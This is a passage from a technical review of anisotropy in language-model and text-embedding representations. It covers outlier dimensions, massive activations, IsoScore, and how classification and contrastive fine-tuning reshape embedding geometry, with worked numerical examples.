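Cosine can still be informative when one coordinate contributes much of its value. Suppose 767 coordinates vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and one more always equals 50. The mean pairwise cosine is then about 2,500/3,267, or 0.77. The constant coordinate raises every cosine by a similar amount, so it hardly affects which pairs rank as most similar, and it adds nothing to the first-component share. Now suppose the coordinate is 50 for half of the vectors and −50 for the other half. The mean pairwise cosine drops to about 0, the first-component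 share rises to 77%, and cosine mostly reflects whether two vectors have the same sign in that coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates and measured how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. In BERT's layer 11, after one coordinate was deleted, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's last layer, after three were deleted, they explained 23%. The dominant coordinates therefore determined which tokens looked alike, as well as raising the average cosine.

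Their remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between words then agreed better with human similarity ratings in nearly every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. Earlier work had found that the last layers represented word meaning less well. After standardisation, those layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant coordinates there also had very high variance.

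Standardising acts on each coordinate separately, so it can't remove a dominant direction that many correlated coordinates share. If the first component's share of variance stays high after standardising, an outlier dimension doesn't fully explain it. The decomposition also works for nearest-neighbour cosine when applied to each vector and its nearest neighbour instead of random pairs.

Newer models have the same problem. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found dominant coordinates in the multilingual speech model XLSR-53, most clearly in layers 22 and 23. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared the patterns of cosines among emotion representations in twelve models. The pattern in the base version of Gemma-3 1B had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven, including 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned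 version. The paper attributes this to anisotropy so strong that the cosines are mostly noise, which would mean that the low correlations are not evidence that the model represents emotions in an unusual way. This explanation is plausible, but standardising the hidden states and checking whether the correlations rise would test it more directly.

### Outlier dimensions and what the model does with them

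Timkey and van Schijndel also set one coordinate at a time to zero within a layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict this in *BERT Busters*. They looked for coordinates whose layer-normalisation scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers, and found two in BERT-base. Setting the scaling factors and biases of these two to zero in all twelve layers, a change to 48 parameters, raised the model's loss at predicting masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling random pairs of other coordinates gave a loss of 2.31. Disabling the two outliers also made BERT's vectors fairly uniform, so Kovaleva and colleagues consider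 the outliers the likely cause of its narrow cone.

The two results are compatible. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate in every layer, so the damage could build up, while Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer near the end, where little or no computation remained.

Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling both outliers after fine-tuning BERT on a task lowered its score by 9 to 44 points, depending on the task, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by at most 3. The trained network relies on its outlier dimensions, but it can learn to work without them during fine-tuning.

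### Massive activations at first tokens and separators

Outlier dimensions are large for most tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different phenomenon, in which a few coordinates take enormous values at just a few tokens. A value counts as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. The massive values in that model were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". None of the massive coordinates in the two LLaMA2 models was an outlier dimension in the usual sense.

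The previous section suggested replacing large channels with their average values instead of removing them. Sun and colleagues did this for massive activations. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B reduced average accuracy from 69.0% to 36.8%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.9%. Accuracy therefore depends on these activations being present but hardly on how they vary.

Massive activations remain common in 2026. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced their onset to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, from the layer where massive activations appear, the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction for every input.

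Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token can produce a dominant direction by itself. Let $x_0$ be the first token's hidden state, $M$ its squared length, $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$. The largest squared singular value of the uncentred matrix is the largest sum of squared projections onto any one direction. It must therefore be at least as large as the sum for the direction of $x_0$:

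$$\sigma_1^2\ \ge\ M+\sum_{i\neq0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i\ \ge\ M.$$

The uncentred share is therefore at least $M/(M+R)$. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's hidden state is normally about a hundred times as long as the others. In a text of 128 tokens, that gives a share of at least 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%, even if the other 127 hidden states are perfectly isotropic. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward contribution that makes the first token's hidden state so long, the variance no longer collapsed onto one direction.

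Centring doesn't help. If many such texts have ordinary tokens with variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions and first tokens that all share the same long vector, the measurement section's formula for a partly shifted probe set gives a centred share of 98.7% as well. Before centring, the first tokens barely change nearest-neighbour cosine, because only one token in 128 has a near-duplicate. But they move the mean, so subtracting it gives the ordinary tokens a shared offset. In a set of 10,000 tokens, centring raises the ordinary tokens' nearest-neighbour cosine from about 0.15 to 0.47.

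*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the effect in real models. In the middle layers of ten models, the first-component share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the first token of each text lowered the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B it was still 99.7%, presumably because other tokens have massive activations too. Massive activations appear after the first few layers and fade in the last few, so they may also explain much of the middle-layer peak that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in decoders.

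A share this high can also hide real changes. Suppose narrow fine-tuning shifts half of the ordinary tokens enough to add a variance of 192 in a new direction. The share rises from 0.13% to 20% when first tokens are excluded, as in the measurement section, but falls from 98.7% to 98.4% when they are included. Delisle and Tan found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many simple features. Their autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

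Mean pooling changes which measure the first token distorts. If ordinary token vectors are unrelated, the sum of 127 of them is only about 11 times as long as a single one. The first token's vector is 100 times as long as an ordinary one, so it dominates the average, and the pooled vectors of any two 128-token texts have a cosine of about 0.99. The first-component share is unaffected as long as all the texts have the same length. If half of them have 64 tokens instead, averaging dilutes their first token only half as much. The share then rises to about 93%, and the first component mostly reflects text length.

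Leaving out first tokens does not always remove the cone. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found that pairs of first tokens had a mean cosine above 0.99, but the other tokens still averaged 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. In hidden states, first tokens mainly distort the first-component share, and outlier dimensions explain more of the high cosines.

### Isotropic clusters

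Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave another reason to doubt global measures. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, they found isolated clusters in the hidden states of models such as BERT and argued that the hidden states are isotropic when measured within clusters. Ding and colleagues suggested that this may be why isotropy calibration brings so little benefit, since a model with local isotropy may already be using its space well.

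Local isotropy doesn't hold equally for all models. When Rajaee and Pilehvar centred each cluster separately, as the measurement section described, BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic but GPT-2 did not, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had found. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the results differ because Cai and colleagues relied on cosine. All three models are old, and Cai and colleagues found low-dimensional curved surfaces as well as clusters, so local isotropy is at best a partial description of embedding spaces.

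Clusters affect nearest-neighbour cosine and first-component variance differently. Suppose 10,000 vectors in 768 dimensions form equal clusters. Each cluster has a variance of 1 in every direction, and its centre has a squared length of 768.

| Arrangement | Nearest-neighbour cosine | First-component share |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters with opposite centres | 0.57 | 50% |
| 100 clusters with perpendicular centres | 0.55 | 0.6% |
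| One cluster, centred on its own mean | about 0.15 or less | 0.13% |

The first component's share of the variance depends on how the cluster centres are arranged. Two centres put half of the variance on one line, while a hundred spread that half over 99 directions. Nearest-neighbour cosine is almost the same in both arrangements, because each vector's nearest neighbour is nearly always in its own cluster and shares its centre. So although nearest-neighbour cosine is a local measure, it doesn't show whether a cluster is isotropic inside. Testing that requires subtracting each cluster's mean first, which lowers the cosine to the chance level in this example. If the cosine stayed high, that would be evidence of finer clusters, low-dimensional structure or duplicates.

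### IsoScore and the tests that cosine fails

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore because they thought existing measures didn't test for isotropy as they define it, namely equal variance in all directions. It takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix and rescales the list to length $\sqrt d$, which makes the overall size of the vectors irrelevant:

$$\hat\lambda=\sqrt d\,\frac{\lambda}{\|\lambda\|}.$$

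If all the variances are equal, every entry of $\hat\lambda$ is 1. The "isotropy defect" is the distance from that ideal, divided by the largest distance possible:

$$\delta=\frac{\|\hat\lambda-\mathbf 1\|}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}}.$$

The next step converts the defect into a number of dimensions in use, and the last one puts that number on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$k=\frac{\left(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\right)^2}{d},\qquad \text{IsoScore}=\frac{k-1}{d-1}.$$

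Substituting the definition of $\delta$ simplifies this a good deal:

$$k=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

IsoScore rescales $k$, the participation ratio from the measurement section. With variances of 3 and 1 in two dimensions, $k$ is 16/10, or 1.6, and IsoScore is 0.6.

Rudman and colleagues tested five measures for six properties. IsoScore had all of them. Mean pairwise cosine had only one, which is that rotating the vectors doesn't change the result. It failed the other five tests. The moved and stretched squares in the background section illustrate two of these failures, since the average rises when the mean changes and doesn't respond when the largest variance grows. Mean pairwise cosine also failed on:

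- **Counting dimensions.** The average is near 0 for a centred cloud, however many dimensions it fills.
- **Mixing populations.** When the points come partly from a line and partly from a ball, the score doesn't follow the proportions.
- **Rescaling the variance.** This failure is puzzling, because multiplying centred vectors by a constant doesn't change any of their cosines.

They also tested the share of variance in the leading components, which failed the tests for largest variance, counting dimensions and mixing. The first failure must come from counting several components, because the first component's share always rises when only its own variance grows. They did not test nearest-neighbour cosine, which would fail the test for the mean too.

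Mean pairwise cosine had suggested that deeper layers are more anisotropic, but IsoScore did not decline significantly with depth in the GPT and BERT models tested. All the scores were below 0.18, so by this measure the models were strongly anisotropic at every layer.

However, IsoScore doesn't solve the problem of first tokens. If the first component has a share $w$ of the variance, $k$ is at most $1/w^2$. A share of 97% limits $k$ to 1.06, which makes IsoScore less than 0.0001 in 768 dimensions. None of the six tests includes a few vectors a hundred times longer than the rest.

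### Training choices can make cosine arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosine can mislead even without outliers. They studied linear recommendation models, which learn item embeddings as the rows of a matrix $B$. Given a table $X$ of users and items, one common training objective is

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2.$$

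The loss depends on $A$ and $B$ only through the product $AB^\top$. Multiplying any column of $A$ by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of $B$ by the same number therefore leaves the loss and every prediction unchanged, but it can change the cosines between items, whose embeddings are the rows of $B$. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first column of $B$ moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8, and tripling the second column instead gives −0.8. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one such rescaling makes the cosine 0 for every pair of different items.

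Penalising the two factors separately, much as weight decay does, removes this freedom. The cosines are then unique, but they depend on the penalty. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They prove their results only for linear models but expect similar or larger problems in deep networks.

The rescaling example at the end of the previous section relies on the same freedom. In a transformer with an untied output table, the rescaling is exact at the final normalisation, where the learned scale and offset for a coordinate can grow while the matching column of the output table shrinks by the same factor. The cosines and first-component share of both the output table and the final hidden states can then change a great deal without affecting any prediction. Weight decay and the optimiser presumably favour some scalings over others, so real values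 aren't random, but comparing separately trained models at this point in the network is still risky. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning is safer, because both versions start from the same scaling.

The error in cosine can also depend on word frequency. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between BERT's hidden states understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements, even after controlling for words with several meanings. Subtracting one average from every cosine, as Ethayarajh did in 2019, can't correct this because the error differs between words.

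### The distortion is still real

Defenders of the measurements can reply that an outlier dimension is part of the model, so a cosine that reflects it is not a measurement error. Massive activations are also part of the model, and they can affect how it runs. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Gemma-3 could exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, and that this led to infinite values during inference and fine-tuning.

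Outlier dimensions also cause practical harm when a system compares raw vectors by cosine. When Hämmerl and colleagues used XLM-R's sentence vectors to find translations, setting the coordinate responsible for most of the high cosines to zero made the best match stand out much more clearly from the other candidates. A related model fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.35, compared with 0.92 for XLM-R. Without any correction, it did much better than XLM-R, and it gained little or nothing from making its vectors more isotropic.

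Parupudi ran a broader test in 2026, scoring sentence pairs from seven datasets with nineteen encoders. In the nine encoders where one coordinate had more than 1% of the variance, cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with the correct labels. Comparing the rank order of coordinates instead, which limits the influence of any single coordinate, raised the correlation by about 0.05. Deleting the top ten principal components raised cosine's correlation to 0.42 and removed most of the advantage of other measures. Most of that advantage remained when ten random directions were deleted instead. In the other ten encoders, deleting the top components made cosine slightly worse, so the leading directions in those encoders contained useful information.

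In this study, the first-component share was also a good predictor of where cosine fails. Across the nineteen encoders, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine, although GPT-2, an extreme case, probably accounts for part of that correlation.

The sceptics are therefore right that a high cosine or first-component variance share is often weak evidence about most of the coordinates or tokens. But standardising the vectors or leaving out first tokens changes what is being measured. A low nearest-neighbour cosine on standardised vectors does not rule out problems in a search system that stores and compares the raw ones.

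## What narrow training does to encoders and text-embedding models

Narrow fine-tuning can make an encoder's vectors more or less anisotropic, depending mostly on the training objective. A classifier only has to keep a few groups apart, so other differences between texts can shrink. A model that compares texts has to distinguish each one from many others, which favours spreading the vectors out. Most of the evidence fits this pattern, though hardly any of it uses nearest-neighbour cosine.

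### Sentence similarity in BERT and RoBERTa

The early evidence is mainly of historical interest, because it covers one task and two small encoders. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. The models averaged each sentence's hidden states and compared the averages by cosine. The table gives the rank correlation between these cosines and the human ratings, times 100, followed by the partition-function score for isotropy.

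| Treatment of the hidden states | BERT, pretrained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pretrained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.14; 0.000011 | 84.41; 0.0041 | 33.99; 0.0000025 | 81.08; 0.00033 |
| Centred | 59.70; 0.00011 | 84.94; 0.0066 | 37.66; 0.083 | 81.34; 0.0061 |
| Centred, top 12 directions removed | 69.20; 0.59 | 82.14; 0.22 | 65.99; 0.86 | 79.71; 0.18 |
| The same, cluster by cluster | 74.01; 0.83 | 64.43; 0.60 | 73.86; 0.95 | 60.96; 0.28 |

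Fine-tuning raised BERT's isotropy score from 0.000011 to 0.0041, but the hidden states were still highly anisotropic, since a perfectly isotropic set would score 1. Greater isotropy can't explain the fine-tuned model's better correlation, because the cluster-by-cluster correction gave the pretrained model an isotropy score about 200 times that of the fine-tuned one but a correlation of only 74.01.

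Even the small rise in isotropy is uncertain, because the partition-function score is very sensitive to vector length. If a shared offset dominates, as in cloud A in the measurement section, halving the length of every vector would raise the score from 0.000011 to 0.0033. The rise may therefore only reflect shorter vectors.

Removing the top 12 directions helped both pretrained models and hurt both fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned BERT lost little when Rajaee and Pilehvar deleted the weakest 700 of its 768 directions, reaching a correlation of 82.93. They conclude that the top directions carry essential knowledge about the task, but "essential" seems too strong. BERT did about equally well with only its top 68 directions and with all but its top 12, so directions 13 to 68, which both versions kept, may hold much of what it needs. RoBERTa did slightly better without its top 12 directions (79.71)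 than without its weakest 700 (78.59). It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning changed what the top directions contain, so that they helped with comparing sentences, where before they had mostly interfered.

Fine-tuning also broke up clusters of words with similar frequency, which could be one reason for the improvement. Classifiers usually read only the hidden state of the classification token, a special token at the start of every input. In most layers, this token was much more anisotropic than the tokens as a whole.

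### Why a good classifier can look collapsed

In the background section, complete neural collapse on ten equally common classes gave a nearest-neighbour cosine of 1 and a first-component share of about 0.11. With $K$ such classes, the variance divides evenly over $K-1$ directions, so the share is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With two classes it is 100%, even if one class is more common than the other.

Fine-tuning usually stops well before the classes merge completely. The next table shows intermediate stages for 10,000 centred vectors in 768 dimensions whose remaining variance is equal in all directions.

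| Share of variance between classes | Nearest-neighbour cosine | First component, 2 classes | First component, 3 classes | First component, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | about 0.56 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 90% | about 0.91 | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 50% | 11% |

In a two-way classifier that has solved its task, nearest-neighbour cosine and first-component variance would both be high enough to suggest a badly degenerate representation. With ten classes, only nearest-neighbour cosine would be that high. Mean pairwise cosine would not reveal the change in any of these cases, just as it did not for the stretched square in the background section.

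Collapse still removes information. If all positive film reviews have the same vector, nobody can use those vectors to find reviews that discuss the acting. This loss matters only if someone uses the vectors for something other than predicting the original labels.

### How much of a task one coordinate can carry

Real classifiers go partway towards this extreme, some further than others. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five two-way language tasks with four random seeds each. For every fine-tuned model, they classified sentences only by whether the coordinate with the highest variance was above or below a threshold.

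GPT-2 scored 81.9% on average with its whole vector and 79.7% with the single coordinate. On the sentiment task SST-2, the difference was less than 0.1 points. ALBERT dropped from 85.4% to 80.1%, BERT from 83.6% to 69.4%, and RoBERTa from 88.2% to 71.2%. All of these models are small, and no task had more than two classes.

Variance and accuracy were positively correlated across single coordinates. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff interpret their results as evidence that outlier dimensions store task knowledge. Partial class merging would produce the same pattern even if outliers had no special role. When two classes shrink to points, each coordinate's variance is proportional to the squared gap between the classes on that coordinate, so the coordinates with the most variance also separate the classes best.

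Variance can also have other sources, as in BERT. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, BERT lost about 22% of its accuracy when using only its largest outlier dimension, but 0.56% when using only its fifth largest. The largest was presumably left over from pretraining, since the study found that outlier dimensions from pretraining generally persisted through fine-tuning. GPT-2 kept the same top three.

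In GPT-2, fine-tuning raised the variance of the existing outlier dimensions but lowered their mean values. The lower means shrank the offset that embeddings share in those dimensions, which could reduce mean pairwise cosine. The variance also became less equal across dimensions, which could raise the first component's share. Whether fine-tuning made GPT-2 more or less anisotropic may therefore depend on the measure.

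### Why contrastive training spreads vectors out

The contrastive loss in the background section pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, turned these two effects into separate measures for vectors $f(x)$ of unit length. Alignment is the average squared distance between the two members of a matching pair, and uniformity is

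$$\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2},$$

averaged over random pairs. Lower is better for both. They proved that, as the number of non-matching examples grows, the contrastive loss approaches the following, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the model:

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{matching}}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big].$$

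The first term is lowest when matching texts have identical vectors. The second is lowest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, if an encoder can achieve this. An even covering has a first-component share of $1/d$ and a nearest-neighbour cosine at the chance level, so an encoder that minimised both terms would trigger neither warning.

Wang and Isola point out that minimising the average inner product would not be enough, because any set with a mean of zero achieves the minimum. For example, two classes that have each collapsed to a point, on opposite sides of the sphere, have the same average inner product as an even covering. But their uniformity score is about −0.7, compared with about −4 for an even covering in 768 dimensions.

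The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, determines how much weight each non-matching text gets. A text with a cosine of 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.5 at $\tau=0.05$, but only 1.5 times the weight at $\tau=1$. With a low temperature, contrastive training therefore mainly pushes each text away from its closest wrong neighbours, which determine nearest-neighbour cosine. The dispersion loss discussed earlier, by contrast, worked better when it treated all pairs fairly evenly.

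### SimCSE and the limits of uniformity

The best-known application to sentences is *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021). The unsupervised version passes each sentence through BERT twice with different dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It treats the two outputs as a matching pair and the other sentences in the batch as non-matching examples. Across seven sentence-similarity benchmarks, the average correlation with human ratings was 56.7 for plain BERT, 66.3 after whitening and 76.3 for unsupervised SimCSE. Training with labelled pairs, in which one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it, raised SimCSE's average to 81.6.

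Gao, Yao and Chen argue mathematically that the loss flattens the spectrum. If $W$ is the matrix of $m$ unit-length sentence vectors, the second term of the loss limits the sum of all the entries of $WW^\top$. When those entries are positive, the sum is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to $m$, so lowering the largest one would raise the sum of the others.

This bound is uninformative because the largest eigenvalue can never exceed $m$, and the sum is always greater than $m$ when the entries are positive, since the diagonal entries alone add up to $m$. A lower bound is more useful. The largest eigenvalue divided by $m$, which is the uncentred first-component share, is at least the average entry of $WW^\top$. For a large set, a mean pairwise cosine of 0.5 therefore implies an uncentred share of at least about 50%, and reducing the cosine allows a smaller share.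 This lower bound concerns the shared offset and does not constrain the centred share.

The measured spectra are better evidence. SimCSE's singular values fell more slowly than BERT's on the same sentences. Whitening flattened the spectrum even more but gave worse correlations, because it also moved similar sentences apart.

Two failed versions of SimCSE also became much more uniform during training, but their alignment got much worse. One used no dropout and the other used the same dropout in both passes, so the members of each matching pair were identical and the model learned nothing from matching them. On the STS-B development set, the correlation fell from 82.5 to 71.1 without dropout and to 43.6 with identical dropout. A lower nearest-neighbour cosine after fine-tuning could therefore mean that the model has pushed apart texts that belong together.

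*SimCSE* also trained a simple classifier on the frozen vectors for each of seven classification tasks. Unsupervised SimCSE averaged 85.8% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for BERT's averaged hidden states, and whitening lowered accuracy. Spreading the vectors out greatly improved cosine comparisons but made little difference to a trained classifier, which can learn its own weights for each direction.

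Later work on other models and tasks is broadly consistent. Yavas, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relation Between Fine-Tuning, Topological Properties, and Task Performance*, trained embeddings to distinguish word senses. Embeddings that only brought uses of the same sense closer together did worse on tasks, while the best ones also had high isotropy and balanced uniformity. *CSE-SFP* (2025) found that contrastive training also reduced anisotropy in sentence vectors from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The fall in the chemistry search model's mean pairwise cosine, described in the measurement section, fits this pattern.

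### One model with two geometries

However, contrastive training doesn't always produce isotropic vectors. Many recent embedding models read a short prompt describing the task before each text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, encoded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with prompts for different kinds of tasks and computed IsoScore each time.

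| Model | Classification | Clustering | Search query | Search passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| E5-mistral | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| SFR-2 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| mE5-large-inst | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.140 |
| Nomic | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.213 |

Within each row the weights and the texts are the same, so the prompt must cause the differences. In the first three models, which all have about seven billion parameters, prompts for classification and clustering made the vectors far less isotropic than the other prompts did. The effect was much weaker in Nomic, a smaller model that uses fixed prefixes instead of full instructions.

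IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, so these scores also bound the first component's share of the variance. If the participation ratio is $k$, that share is between $1/k$ and $1/\sqrt k$. For gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 dimensions, the participation ratio is about 20 with classification prompts and 280 with similarity prompts. The first component's share is therefore roughly 5% to 22% for classification and 0.4% to 6% for similarity. These ranges are approximate because the scores are averages over several prompts.

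Tsukagoshi and Sasano then kept only the first few coordinates of each vector. On classification, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 with two coordinates, slightly better than the older E5-large with all 1,024 (75.7). With 128 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 lost about 0.8 points on clustering, while E5-large lost about 13. Retrieval and similarity scores fell faster. The classification tasks include judging whether a review is positive and whether a comment is toxic. Such tasks may need very few dimensions, so two coordinates might not be enough for a task with fifty labels.

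The cause remains open. One possibility is that training for classification prompts treats texts with the same label as matching pairs. The contrastive loss would then pull whole classes together, with an effect like that of an ordinary classifier. This would also explain how a contrastively trained model can be less isotropic than plain BERT-large, whose averaged hidden states had an IsoScore of 0.097. Ordinary SimCSE training, which uses no labels, gave BERT-large a score of 0.161.

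### Medical search models

A comparison of models for searching medical documents helps separate the effect of the training data's subject from that of the training objective. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, tested 13 configurations on three sets of 100 documents. Phi-3-mini, BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and BERT, none of which had retrieval training, all had a mean pairwise cosine above 0.92. Most retrieval models fell between 0.65 and 0.92, and three configurations were lower.

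| Model | Mean pairwise cosine | Mean reciprocal rank | Change after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.926 | 0.250 | +0.200 |
| BioBERT, further trained on biomedical text | 0.958 | 0.398 | +0.196 |
| BGE, trained for retrieval | 0.65 to 0.92 | 0.872 | −0.046 |
| BioLORD, trained on biomedical similarity | 0.300 | 0.798 | −0.021 |
| E5-Mistral, last token with instruction | 0.546 | 0.318 | +0.304 |
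| E5-Mistral, averaged without instruction | 0.751 | 0.663 | +0.066 |

BGE has the same architecture as BERT but did far better after retrieval training. BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text but not for retrieval, had a slightly higher mean pairwise cosine than BERT, although it retrieved more accurately. Mikkelsen concludes that the training objective matters more than the subject of the training data, but notes that the models in each pair also differ in other ways.

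Within the groups, though, cosine is a poor guide to retrieval performance. BioLORD had the most spread-out documents and still did worse than BGE. E5-Mistral had a lower cosine in its recommended setting than with plain averaging, but its retrieval was much worse. Its score of 0.318 is surprisingly low for a model built for retrieval, so the set-up may not have suited it.

Whitening improved the first two models in the table and hurt BGE and BioLORD, much as removing top directions had helped pretrained BERT and hurt the fine-tuned version. These effects are rough estimates, because each whitening matrix was computed from only 80 documents in at least 768 dimensions. For several models, changing a small constant that stabilises the calculation reversed the sign of the effect.

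The improvement in the retrieval-trained encoders came late in the network. BGE's mean reciprocal rank was 0.106 at layer 4 of 12, and most of the recovery came in the last one or two layers, where mean pairwise cosine also fell and the participation ratio rose. The contrastive loss acts directly only on the final output, so measuring a middle layer could miss its main effect.

### Tighter tokens, looser texts

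*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) found that contrastively trained encoders tend to concentrate the token hidden states within each text around their average, while the averages of different texts move apart.

This raises the cosines between tokens of the same text, just as a larger shared offset would. If the tokens' average squared distance from their mean falls from 1 to 0.1 times the squared length of the mean, a typical cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Nearest-neighbour cosine over hidden states would rise too, since most tokens have close neighbours in their own text, but it could fall over pooled text vectors at the same time. A report that fine-tuning made a model "more anisotropic" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the vectors were hidden states or pooled text vectors.

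Hara and colleagues were interested in what averaging hides. Two texts can have the same average even if their tokens are spread out very differently. Their score for this is

$$(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma,$$

where $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two averages and $d_\Sigma$ the distance between the two covariance matrices, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. They call a high score "collapse", but it isn't one of the four senses in the background section. Over about 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the mean score was 0.396 for BERT, 0.193 for a mean-pooled SimCSE, 0.029 for E5-base and 0.018 for GTE-base. One of the eight fine-tuned encoders went the other way, from 0.242 to 0.313.

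Lower scores correlated with better results on a large embedding benchmark (rank correlation −0.68). The 12 models compared included the four pretrained ones, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between models with and without contrastive training. *CSE-SFP* reports that its training made tokens within a sentence less alike, which seems to contradict the finding about concentration. Pooling may explain the difference, because averaging favours similar tokens, while other ways of forming a text vector don't necessarily do so.

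### Local dimension and continued pretraining

Classification and contrastive training both change the overall shape of a set of vectors, but the number of directions in which vectors vary near a given point can change separately. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) tracked this local dimension during training on dialogue, emotion recognition and arithmetic. Performance tended to improve after the average local dimension fell. They also used the average to detect overfitting and to predict when further training would stop helping.

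This fits the idea that a model improves on a narrow task by discarding variation it doesn't need. It isn't evidence about the first-component share, because vectors can occupy few dimensions locally and still curve through many dimensions overall. The two kinds of measure disagree in Tsukagoshi and Sasano's results for SFR-2. Classification prompts gave a slightly higher intrinsic dimension than search-passage prompts (37 against 35), but an IsoScore about one-seventh as high.

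Continued pretraining, which trains a model further on unlabelled text from one domain, gives a tentative result in the other direction. In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of FinBERT, a Finnish version of BERT, to predict masked words in different collections of text. They then trained simple classifiers on each copy's frozen classification-token vectors. The copies whose effective rank and partition-function score rose most also tended to improve most at classification.

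The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is weak. They had labels for only nine of the collections, and they compared 91 features of training with 129 measures of classification without correcting for the number of comparisons. With nine data points, about 5% of correlations between unrelated quantities would exceed 0.67 in absolute value, or nearly 600 of the 11,739 they computed. Isotropy may also have risen because the model learned more from unfamiliar text, since the relative drop in training loss was an even more prominent predictor. In early experiments that fine-tuned the whole network on the classification task, the advantage of continued pretraining largely disappeared.

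## What narrow training does to generative language models

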